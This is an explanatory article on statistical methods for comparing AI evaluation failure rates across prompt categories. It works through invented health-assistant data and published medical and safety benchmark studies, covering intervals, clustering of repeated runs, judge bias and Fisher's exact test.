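# Comparing AI failure rates across categories of test prompts, and what subgroup P values can show

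## What it means to say that a model fails more on one kind of prompt

Developers and outside evaluators test an AI model by giving it a set of inputs and checking each output against a rule. When the inputs cover several topics, the evaluator usually calculates a failure rate for each topic as well as for the whole set, and some topic has the highest rate. The evaluator then wants to claim, for example, that the model is weakest on medication doses. That claim compares the failure rate on questions about doses with the rate on all the other questions, and the evaluator often has only ten or twenty questions about doses.

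A developer may act on such a claim by retraining the model on the weak topic. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the problems in MATH, a published set of mathematics questions, by the skill each one needs. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. Training data aimed at weaknesses found in this way raised accuracy on MATH two and a half times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general. A company that deploys a model may instead block questions on the weak topic or attach a warning to the answers. Claims about a category also reach regulators. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, and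 suggested that such tools may need safety evaluation before they reach the market, as medical devices do. All of these measures cost money, which is wasted if the category looked weak only because of the questions the evaluator happened to write.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an evaluator tests a health assistant with 60 questions. Each question is a *test prompt*, an input written to test a model, such as "I took two ibuprofen tablets an hour ago, can I take two more?" A *response* is one output of the model to a prompt. An evaluator may run the same prompt several times to collect several responses, but here the model answers each prompt once.

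A *failure* is a response that breaks the test's pass rule, such as a reply that approves the second dose of ibuprofen. A *subgroup*, or category, is a set of test prompts that share a label. Here the label is the topic, but it could also be the prompt's language or length. *The rest* means all test prompts outside the subgroup being discussed. For medication doses, the rest is the 50 prompts on the other five topics.

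| Category (invented data) | Test prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication doses | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Drug interactions | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Emergency symptoms | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Pregnancy | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Mental health | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Nutrition | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All categories | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The model fails on 5 of the 10 prompts about medication doses (50%) and on 7 of the other 50 (14%), a gap of 36 percentage points.

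These rates depend on the pass rule as much as on the model. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen dosing. The correct answer was yes, no, or that the question left out something needed to decide. GPT-4o-mini answered 54.3% of the questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, answered 53.0% correctly. The two fail at about the same rate if every wrong answer counts as a failure. But if only approving a prohibited dose counts, GPT-4o-mini failed on 48.2% of the relevant questions and Qwen2.5-14B on 14.0%.

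### Null hypothesis, P value and confidence interval

The *null hypothesis* in such a comparison is usually that the true failure rate is the same inside and outside the subgroup. In the invented example, this means that the model would fail equally often on dose questions and on the others if the evaluator could ask an unlimited number of both, and that the 36-point gap was due to chance.

The *P value* is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. For the invented data, it is the probability of a gap at least as wide as the one between 50% and 14% if the topic makes no difference. Because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis, the P value cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though readers often take it for that. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*,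 Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) emphasize the other assumptions. A P value may be small because the null hypothesis is false, because the researchers violated the study's protocol, or because someone selected that comparison for its small P value.

A *confidence interval* is a range made by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. If many evaluators repeated the invented test with fresh prompts, and each computed a valid 95% interval for the failure rate on medication doses, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many uses, not the chance that any one computed interval contains the true rate. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that a high proportion of people questioned by researchers overstate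 how certain it is that a particular interval contains the true value.

A comparison is *planned* if the evaluator fixes it before seeing the results, and *exploratory* otherwise. Suppose one evaluator wrote "compare medication doses with the rest" into the test plan, while another chose the same comparison after seeing that medication doses had the highest failure rate in the table of invented results. Both would compute the same P value from the same counts, but the second evaluator had six rows to choose from, and the P value is not adjusted for that choice. Presenting an exploratory finding as planned invites too much confidence in it, as *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* warns.

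### The prompts in the test and the prompts outside it

"The model is weakest on medication doses" may mean that the model did worst on the ten dose prompts in the test, that it would also do worst on similar prompts nobody has tried, or that something about doses makes it fail. An evaluator can establish the first without learning much about the other two.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues named the first two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 as report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark (a standard test set). *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Accuracy is the share of successes, so each term has a corresponding failure rate.

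The two quantities carry different amounts of uncertainty. Suppose the model in the invented example always gives the same response to the same prompt. Its failure rate on the ten dose prompts is then exactly 50%, and running them again would not change it. Its failure rate on dose questions in general is still very uncertain, because ten other dose questions might have produced two failures, or eight. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of AI 800-3, accordingly shows wider confidence intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. It adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

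Which of the two an evaluator should report depends on the purpose. Most of the decisions described above concern future users, who will ask questions that are not in the test. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues for estimating results for this wider set of questions, and describes test questions as drawn from an unseen "question universe".

The 52% failure rate for ChatGPT Health depends heavily on the choice of vignettes (short written cases). It comes from 33 failures in 64 responses to four vignettes, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Two vignettes described a worsening asthma attack, whose urgency the tool underrated in 15 of 16 versions without test results and 13 of 16 with them. The other two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it underrated in none of the 16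 versions without test results and 5 of 16 with them. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and found no case of too little urgency in 128 responses. Across all six conditions, the tool failed in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Both percentages are correct for the vignettes they cover, but the rate among real emergencies depends on how often patients have each kind of condition, which these responses don't measure.

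### When a P value bears on unseen prompts

A P value computed across prompts can support a conclusion about untested prompts only if the tested prompts represent a wider population. The standard calculation treats them as a random draw from that population. In *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020) call random sampling or an equivalent indispensable for using P values.

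Few AI benchmarks choose their questions by random sampling. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their questions, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets. Only 16.0% included statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, so the usual fault is to give no measure of uncertainty.

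The conclusions a P value can support therefore depend on how the prompts were chosen. If the evaluator in the invented example drew each set of ten at random from the questions users sent last year, the P value applies to last year's questions. But suppose a pharmacist wrote the dose prompts to make the model fail, while a colleague wrote plain questions for the other five categories. A small P value might then be good evidence that failure rates differ between tricky dose questions and plain questions on other topics, but it would give a developer little idea of the failures ordinary users will meet.

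Most real tests fall between these extremes, with someone picking questions that look typical. Kousar and colleagues took 145 of their 230 questions from the discussion site Reddit and most of the others from existing datasets, selecting relevant ones by hand. They state that the set does not represent the full range or frequency of consumers' questions about medication. An evaluator may still treat such prompts as if they were a random sample, but must justify this from knowledge of how people chose them.

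### Why a model fails in a category

A category can have a truly higher failure rate for reasons that have little to do with its label. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied how predictive models perform across groups of people. They showed that even the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally across groups whose data differ. Explaining a gap therefore requires explicit assumptions about causes and an analysis that controls for other differences between the groups.

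The same caution applies to prompts. Suppose that most of the dose prompts in the invented example require the model to add up earlier doses, and that hardly any other prompts involve arithmetic. The weakness might then be in arithmetic. If so, it would also appear in nutrition prompts that asked for calorie totals, and retraining the model on drug labels would not fix it. Similarly, a lack of drug facts can explain only part of the failures in the real dosing test. When Kousar and colleagues supplied a sheet of drug facts with each question, accuracy rose for all eight models, but by a median of only 3.7 percentage points, and the best model still got a third of the questions wrong.

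The form of the test is another possible cause. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but misses those whose urgency depends on how the illness will develop. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on one version of each of the same four emergency vignettes. With the original wording and a forced choice among four letters, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses. The rate was 50% when the vignettes read like a patient's own message and the models answered in free text, and 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter. In every free-text failure, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day. The graders had to score this as "within 24–48 hours" because the next more urgent option was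 the emergency department.

In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of 25 forced choices, while two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not disprove its reported failures. But they suggest that a failure rate on emergencies may reflect the answer format as well as medical judgement.

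Whether someone needs to know why a model fails depends on the decision. If a company knows that its model will often fail on dose questions, it can justify a warning on them without knowing the cause. But a developer choosing what to retrain on needs some idea of the cause.

### How small categories usually are

Categories in real benchmarks can be as small as ten prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, list several well-known benchmarks that average more than that but still have only tens of questions in a category or in the whole test. FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, an average of 13, and some categories contain fewer than three. CUAD, a test of reading contracts, has 510 documents across 25 types of contract. LiveBench averaged 55 questions per task, MLE Bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and the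 AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems.

Cost is the main reason some test sets have few questions. Questions that are hard enough to challenge current models, or close enough to specialised work, need experts to write and label them, and labelling CUAD alone cost an estimated $2 million. Large benchmarks can have the same problem, because evaluators often break them into sub-tasks. Bowyer and colleagues argue that each sub-task then needs its own analysis, based on its own small number of questions.

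The dosing test has 230 questions in six categories, which range from 13 to 68 questions each. Questions with missing information had the lowest average accuracy, 43.4%, though individual models ranged from 19.4% to 77.8%. Kousar and colleagues published the accuracy for every category but treated comparisons between categories as descriptive because the categories were small and uneven.

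## Estimating a failure rate when the prompts are few and each is run several times

An evaluator who has only ten prompts about medication doses can get more responses by writing new prompts or by running the old ones again. Running them again usually takes much less work. It is also useful because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt safely on one run and dangerously on the next. But repeated runs do little to reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate on dose questions in general, and an analysis that treats every run as independent evidence makes that uncertainty look much smaller than it is.

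### Average failure rate and ever-failed share

Suppose an evaluator has n prompts and runs prompt i a total of kᵢ times, and xᵢ of those runs fail. The *prompt-level failure rate* is the average of the prompts' own failure rates, with every prompt counting once:

prompt-level failure rate = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ / kᵢ)

The *ever-failed share* is the share of prompts that failed at least once in a stated number of runs:

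ever-failed share = (number of prompts with xᵢ ≥ 1) / n

Suppose the evaluator in the health assistant example runs each of the ten dose prompts five times. Four prompts fail every time, one fails three times, one fails twice and four never fail. There are 25 failures in 50 responses, so the prompt-level failure rate is 50%. Six of the ten prompts fail at least once, so the ever-failed share is 60%.

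Running each prompt more times makes the share of runs that fail more stable, but it raises the share of prompts that fail at least once. If a prompt fails with probability p on each run, the chance of at least one failure in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a prompt that fails 2% of the time, that chance is about 10% with five runs and 95% with 150.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured both quantities on AIR-Bench, a published set of 5,694 safety prompts. They ran each prompt five times on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and then 150 more times in a separate experiment. Qwen's unsafe-response rate was 7.50% with five runs and 7.54% with 150. Every prompt had the same number of runs, so this is also the prompt-level failure rate. But the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled from 771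 (14% of the set) to 1,554 (27%). Gemma's rate stayed at 0.63% while its count of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five runs were enough to estimate the average over thousands of prompts, but they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen failed in the longer experiment.

The share of prompts that failed at least once therefore can't be interpreted without the number of runs, and it can be compared between two categories only if their prompts were run equally often. Suppose every prompt in a test fails 10% of the time, and the evaluator runs most prompts once but runs the dose prompts five times because they look suspicious. The expected share that fail at least once is 41% for the dose prompts and 10% for the rest.

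Dividing total failures by total responses also distorts the failure rate when some prompts are run more often than others. If nine prompts pass their only run and a tenth fails all eleven of its runs, 11 of the 20 responses (55%) are failures, but the average of the ten prompts' failure rates is 10%.

The average failure rate better estimates how often users will see a failure, provided the prompts resemble what users ask. The share of prompts that failed at least once matters when a single failure is enough to do harm, for example when someone can keep asking until the model complies.

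### Why repeated runs add little information

Whether repeated runs count as independent evidence depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If it is the failure probability of one particular prompt, every run adds information. Broadwater and Broadwater treat these runs as independent draws. Broadwater (2026) points out in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that this is an approximation, because shared model state or limits on the provider's servers may link the responses, and that uncertainty estimates that ignore these links may be too optimistic.

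When estimating the failure rate on dose questions in general, runs of one prompt are much more strongly linked, because they share the same wording, drug and arithmetic. Once the model has failed a prompt four times, a fifth failure is unsurprising and adds little information about other dose questions.

The AIR-Bench counts show how strong this link can be. Qwen's failures were concentrated on a minority of prompts. If every prompt had the same 7.5% chance of an unsafe response, about 1,840 prompts should have failed at least once in five runs, but only 771 did. In 150 runs, practically every prompt should have failed at least once, but 4,140 never did.

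Statisticians call such linked groups of observations *clusters*. They measure the link by the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, which here is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. It is 0 if all prompts fail at the same rate, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or always passes. A single response has some variance σ², and the average of k responses to one prompt then has the variance

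(σ² / k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If the runs were independent, the variance would be σ²/k. The factor in square brackets, the *design effect*, is the amount by which clustering inflates it. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would carry the same information:

effective number of responses = nk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

In the invented five-run results, ρ is about 0.8. The design effect is therefore 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the 50 responses give about as much information as 12 independent ones. The 40 responses after the first run of each prompt added about as much information as two more prompts would have. Further runs would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed n/ρ, which here is 10/0.8 = 12.5.

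This ceiling matters for tests that run a few prompts many times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes a design with five prompts in each risk category and 100 runs of each prompt at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. Each category has 500 responses, but even if ρ were only 0.5, they would carry no more information about the category than ten independent responses. A failure rate also applies only to the settings used in the test. In the paper's calibration stage, the rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to about 7.6% at temperature 1.

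Copying a data set shows what happens to a test that ignores clustering. Suppose the model in the invented example always repeats itself, and the evaluator runs all 60 prompts five times. The dose prompts now have 25 failures in 50 responses, and the rest have 35 in 250. The rates are still 50% and 14%. A common test divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance, to get a *z statistic*. With the original 60 responses, this is

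z = 0.36 / √(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/10 + 1/50)) = 2.6

With 300 responses, the same formula gives 5.8. The P value (from the normal curve) drops from about 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 100 million, although the evaluator has learned only that the model gives the same result each time it gets the same prompt. Here ρ is 1 and the design effect is 5, so dividing 5.8 by √5 restores the original 2.6.

The simplest remedy is to score each prompt by its own failure rate and analyse those scores. The ten invented dose prompts score 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.47, and dividing it by √10 gives a standard error of 15 percentage points. Treating the 50 responses as independent would give 7 points.

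How much information repeated runs add depends on the model and the task. In *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, five chatbots answered the same 119 questions three times. Grok got 109 right every time and Gemini got 100 right every time, while Copilot got 101, then 100, then 107. Grok's and Gemini's constant totals are what we would see if the second and third attempts added almost no information, though they don't prove that either model missed the same questions each time.

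### Intervals for small counts

The textbook confidence interval for a failure rate p̂ measured on n independent prompts is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The interval formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that an average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, but ten prompts are not many. If none of the ten fails, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never fail. If one fails, the interval runs from −9% to 29%.

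The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. For each possible true rate p, it asks how far an observed rate would normally stray from p, and it keeps every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors. Because the standard error comes from p and not from p̂, it doesn't vanish when there are no failures. Solving for the limits gives, with z = 1.96:

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

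half-width = [z / (1 + z²/n)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

For the 5 failures in 10 dose prompts, z²/n is 0.384.

- The centre is (0.5 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 0.50.
- The half-width is (1.96 / 1.384) × √(0.025 + 0.0096) = 0.26.
- The interval runs from 24% to 76%.

For a category with no failures in 10 prompts, the same steps give:

- The centre is 0.192 / 1.384 = 0.139.
- The half-width is (1.96 / 1.384) × √0.0096 = 0.139.
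- The interval runs from 0% to 28%.

So a perfect score on ten prompts is compatible with a model that fails on a quarter of such questions.

A Bayesian alternative starts from a *prior*, a judgement of how plausible each failure rate is before the test. If the prior is that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely, the failure rate after x failures in n prompts has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 23% to 77% for 5 failures in 10, and from 0.2% to 28% for none in 10. These limits nearly match Wilson's but have a different meaning. Given the prior and the model, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between them.

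The *Beta-binomial model* extends the Bayesian method to repeated runs. In this model, each prompt has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). Here θ is the average rate over all prompts of that kind, d controls how much prompts differ, and ρ = 1/(1 + d). Applied to Qwen's five-run counts on AIR-Bench, the model gives a ρ of about 0.63. It also predicts that about 26% of the prompts will fail at least once in 150 runs, close to the observed 27%.

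Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods by simulation, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they simulated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% textbook intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their nominal level at every size.

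The shortfall can be much larger than that average when categories are small and failure rates are low. If the true failure rate is 10% and the evaluator has ten independent prompts, the textbook interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time, mainly because 35% of such tests produce no failures, which gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 93% of the time.

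Another popular method, the *bootstrap*, redraws the observed results at random thousands of times and measures how much the average varies. Redrawing from ten passes always gives ten passes, so the interval again has zero width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to test interval methods for evalstats, a free program for analysing AI evaluations that also corrects for multiple comparisons. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 items. For a single pass-or-fail rate, evalstats uses Wilson's interval.

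The two works differ on very small samples. Evalstats gives no statistics below 15 items, which would exclude every category in the invented example, though Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely informed by the simulations. Bowyer and colleagues found that Wilson and Beta intervals performed well with as few as three questions. Reporting the interval seems better than leaving it out, because readers can see from "24% to 76%" how little ten prompts can establish, which they can't see from "50%" alone.

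Clustered data are harder to analyze. *Clustered standard errors* add a term to the usual variance for how much results in the same cluster vary together. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with several questions about each passage of text, which are clustered in the same way as repeated runs of one prompt. In small samples, intervals based on clustered standard errors still contained the true value too rarely. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian one based on the Beta-binomial model kept the right coverage at all sample sizes. Mixed models also account for clusters and can estimate all categories together.

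For a rough calculation, an evaluator can put the effective number of responses into Wilson's formula. In the invented example, 25 failures in 50 responses give an interval of 37% to 63% if the runs are treated as independent, but 25% to 75% if the effective number is 12. The wider interval is almost as wide as the one from a single run of each prompt. Evalstats offers a version of Wilson's interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo has left its validation to later work.

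### How two medical studies counted

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, gave 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital to six models, three times each. Two emergency physicians scored the 972 responses from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, next steps and treatment, and a response failed if it scored 3 or lower on any of these. The study also grouped cases by the type of error they were likely to cause. Twenty-two cases involved a rare disease, which gives 66 evaluations per model.

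DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest failure rate on rare diseases, 37.9%, with a Wilson interval of 27.1% to 49.9%. Those limits come from using n = 66, which treats three runs of one case as three independent cases. The published variances allow a rough correction. Differences between rounds of the same case account for 75.2% of the variance in total scores, so the correlation (ρ) between two runs of a case by one model is about 0.25. This gives a design effect of 1.5, which makes the 66 evaluations equivalent to about 44 independent ones and widens the interval to between 25% and 53%. If every run of a case had given the same result, the effective sample size would be 22 and the interval 21% to 58%.

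The error is small here because the models varied so much from run to run. But a ρ calculated from scores averaged over six models is only a guide to any one model's failures. This is clear from the responses the study classed as dangerous, meaning those that scored 2 or lower on any of the three aspects.

| Model | Dangerous responses, of 162 | Cases with at least one dangerous response, of 54 |
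|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12 (7.4%) | 12 (22%) |
| Grok 4 | 11 (6.8%) | 7 (13%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11 (6.8%) | 5 (9%) |

The three models have almost the same failure rate, but GPT-5.1 gave dangerous advice on more than twice as many cases as DeepSeek V3.1. Each of GPT-5.1's twelve failures was on a different case, so its ρ is about zero and its three runs provided separate evidence. DeepSeek V3.1 failed on two cases in all three runs, and its ρ is about 0.7. A hospital could learn to avoid the kinds of case on which DeepSeek V3.1 fails every time, but GPT-5.1's failures would be harder to anticipate from one test.

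The BMJ Open audit *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) has a different kind of cluster, made up of five chatbots' responses to the same question. Tiller and colleagues asked the chatbots ten questions in each of five categories, and experts rated 49.6% of the 250 responses problematic. Each category has 50 responses but only ten prompts. A question that invites misinformation may draw problematic responses from several chatbots, so the five responses to it are not independent evidence about the topic.

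The audit's results suggest that the prompts mattered a great deal. About 49 of the 250 responses were highly problematic, and 40 of those answered open-ended questions, according to the publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Tiller and colleagues reported each category's performance as a mean z-score, with higher values for worse answers. Nutrition was worst at +4.35, followed by athletic performance at +3.74, and vaccines did best at −2.57.

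If these figures behave like ordinary z statistics computed from 50 independent responses per category, they overstate the evidence. Suppose two chatbots' answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is then 3, and dividing by √3 reduces the figure for nutrition from 4.35 to 2.5 and the figure for vaccines from 2.57 to 1.5. The nutrition result would still be somewhat unusual, but the good result for vaccines could easily be due to chance. The true correlation might be smaller, since the five chatbots come from different companies.

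### When the judge errs more in one category

In the BMJ Open audit, two experts from each category rated the chatbots' answers. The raters knew their topics, but they may have differed between categories. If the nutrition experts were stricter than the vaccine experts, nutrition would look worse even if the chatbots handled both topics equally well.

An automated judge (usually another language model) can produce the same illusion. The failure rate that a judge reports is the share of real failures it catches plus the share of good responses it wrongly flags:

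reported rate = (true rate × share of failures caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of good responses flagged)

Suppose the true failure rate is 20% for both dose prompts and other prompts, and the judge catches 90% of failures in each group. It wrongly flags 5% of good responses to other prompts but 25% of good responses to dose prompts, perhaps because it treats any mention of a second tablet as dangerous. The measured failure rates will then be about 22% for other prompts and 38% for dose prompts, a gap of 16 percentage points caused entirely by the judge's errors. Adding more prompts would make this gap look more certain without removing it.

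Good overall agreement with a human does not rule this out. In the AIR-Bench study, the judge (GPT-4o-mini) agreed with one of the researchers on 80% of 200 responses, but Broadwater and Broadwater note that most categories had too few of these responses to check separately. Such errors especially distort an ever-failed share, because one false alarm marks a prompt as failing. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of good responses, a prompt that never fails has a 78% chance of being marked as failing over 150 runs.

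The remedy is to have a person label a random sample of responses in each category and to use the judge's errors on that sample to correct its rate on all of them. Arawjo recommends a method of this type, *prediction-powered inference*. In its basic form:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge flags 38% of the responses to 200 dose prompts. A pharmacist labels a random 40 of all the responses and finds 8 failures (20%), while the judge flagged 15 of the same 40 (37.5%). The judge's rate on the sample is 17.5 percentage points higher than the pharmacist's, so the corrected rate is 38% − 17.5% = 20.5%.

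The correction removes the judge's bias but adds sampling error. If the judge in this example raised eight false alarms and missed one failure, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 8 percentage points, compared with 6 points from the pharmacist's 40 labels alone. The version in evalstats reduces this problem by giving a poor judge less weight. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if the square of its correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. The labelled responses must be a random sample, because a reviewer who checks only suspicious ones will misjudge how often the judge errs. Evalstats also requires at least 15 human labels, so in a category of ten prompts the pharmacist might as well grade every response.

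## Comparing one category with all the other prompts

A two-by-two table holds all the counts needed to compare medication doses with the rest.

| Invented data | Failed | Passed | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication doses | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| The rest | 7 | 43 | 50 | 14% |
| All prompts | 12 | 48 | 60 | 20% |

The *risk difference* is the category's failure rate minus the failure rate of all the other prompts, in percentage points. Here it is 50 − 14 = 36 points.

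Some evaluators subtract the overall rate instead, which gives 50 − 20 = 30 points. This understates the gap, because the ten dose prompts are part of the overall rate and pull it towards their own. The size of the understatement depends on how much of the test the category fills:

category − overall = (1 − category's share of the prompts) × (category − rest)

Dose prompts make up one sixth of the test, so their difference from the overall rate is 5/6 × 36 = 30 points. If they made up half of it and both failure rates stayed the same, that difference would be only 18 points. Comparing the category with the rest gives 36 points in both cases. It also gives two separate groups of prompts, which the standard statistical tests assume.

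### Differences and ratios

The same table yields two other common measures. The *risk ratio* divides one failure rate by the other, 0.50/0.14 = 3.6. The *odds ratio* divides one group's odds of failure (failures per pass) by the other's, (5/5) / (7/43) = 6.1. The model fails 3.6 times as often on doses, so it would be wrong to read the odds ratio as saying that it fails six times as often. NCSS's *Two Proportions*, a guide to statistical software, explains that the two ratios nearly agree when failures are rare.

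Either ratio can also look large when failures are rare, even if few extra responses fail. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is a risk ratio of 4, which is higher than in the invented example. But it means three more failures per thousand prompts, compared with 360 more per thousand for the dose prompts.

Ratios and differences can rank two weaknesses in opposite orders. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, tested Meta's Llama 3.3 on 2,075 generated questions about mental health. Annotators marked hallucinations (incorrect or invented clinical content) and omissions (missing clinical or safety advice). The model hallucinated on 10.9% of questions about specific medications and 2.2% of those about identity and self-perception, a ratio of 5 and a difference of 9 percentage points. It left out necessary advice on 36.2%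 of questions about crisis and suicidality and on about 11% of all the others, a smaller ratio (3.2) but a larger difference (25 points). None of the 98 administrative and legal questions produced a hallucination, so the risk ratio comparing any other topic with them is undefined.

### An interval for the difference

The *Newcombe interval*, named after the statistician Robert Newcombe, combines the Wilson intervals of the two failure rates. Call the rates p₁ and p₂, and their Wilson limits l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂. PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in SAS*, a guide for statisticians in the drug industry, gives the formula:

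lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²]

upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²]

The true gap is smallest if the category's true rate is below its observed rate and the true rate for the rest is above theirs. The lower limit therefore uses the distance from the category's observed rate down to l₁ and the distance from the rest's observed rate up to u₂. The calculation takes the square root of the sum of the squared distances. This gives less than their plain sum, to allow for the fact that both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

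For the invented data, the Wilson interval is 23.7% to 76.3% for doses and 7.0% to 26.2% for the rest.

- The lower limit is 0.36 − √(0.263² + 0.122²) = 0.07.
- The upper limit is 0.36 + √(0.263² + 0.070²) = 0.63.

The interval for the gap runs from 7 to 63 points. A gap of 7 points might not justify retraining the model, while a gap of 63 would make it unfit for dose questions. The interval is this wide mostly because there are only ten dose prompts, so adding prompts on other topics would hardly narrow it.

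The textbook interval for the difference runs from 4 to 68 points, but like the one for a single rate, it is less reliable in small samples. Newcombe compared eleven methods, mainly on groups of 5 to 50, and found that his own method had better coverage than any of the simple ones, according to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small AI tests and found that the textbook interval for a difference contained the true value far too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian interval, partly because they consider Newcombe's harder to implement, but PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* lists four free packages that calculate Newcombe's interval.

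An evaluator should report an interval even when no prompt fails in either group. SAS's standard procedure prints no interval in that case, although the data are still informative. With no failures in 10 dose prompts and none in 50 others, the observed difference is zero and the Newcombe interval runs from −7 to 28 percentage points.

### Fisher's exact test

*Fisher's exact test* gives a P value without relying on a bell curve. Suppose that the topic makes no difference. The 12 failures are then scattered at random over the 60 prompts, and the number that land on dose prompts is like the number of marked tickets in a draw of ten from a bag of 60 with 12 marked. The probability that exactly k of the failures are dose prompts follows the *hypergeometric distribution*:

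P(k) = C(12, k) × C(48, 10 − k) / C(60, 10)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the observed five failures, this is 792 × 1,712,304 / 75,394,027,566 = 0.0180.

| Failures among the 10 dose prompts | Probability if topic makes no difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 0.215 |
| 4 | 0.081 |
| 5 (observed) | 0.0180 |
| 6 | 0.0024 |
| 7 or more | 0.0002 |

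The usual two-sided P value adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more probable than the observed one. Only the last three rows meet that condition, so P = 0.0180 + 0.0024 + 0.0002 = 0.021. Another definition doubles the probability of the smaller tail, which gives 0.041. *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (Lydersen, 2018) presents both definitions, so a report should state which one it uses.

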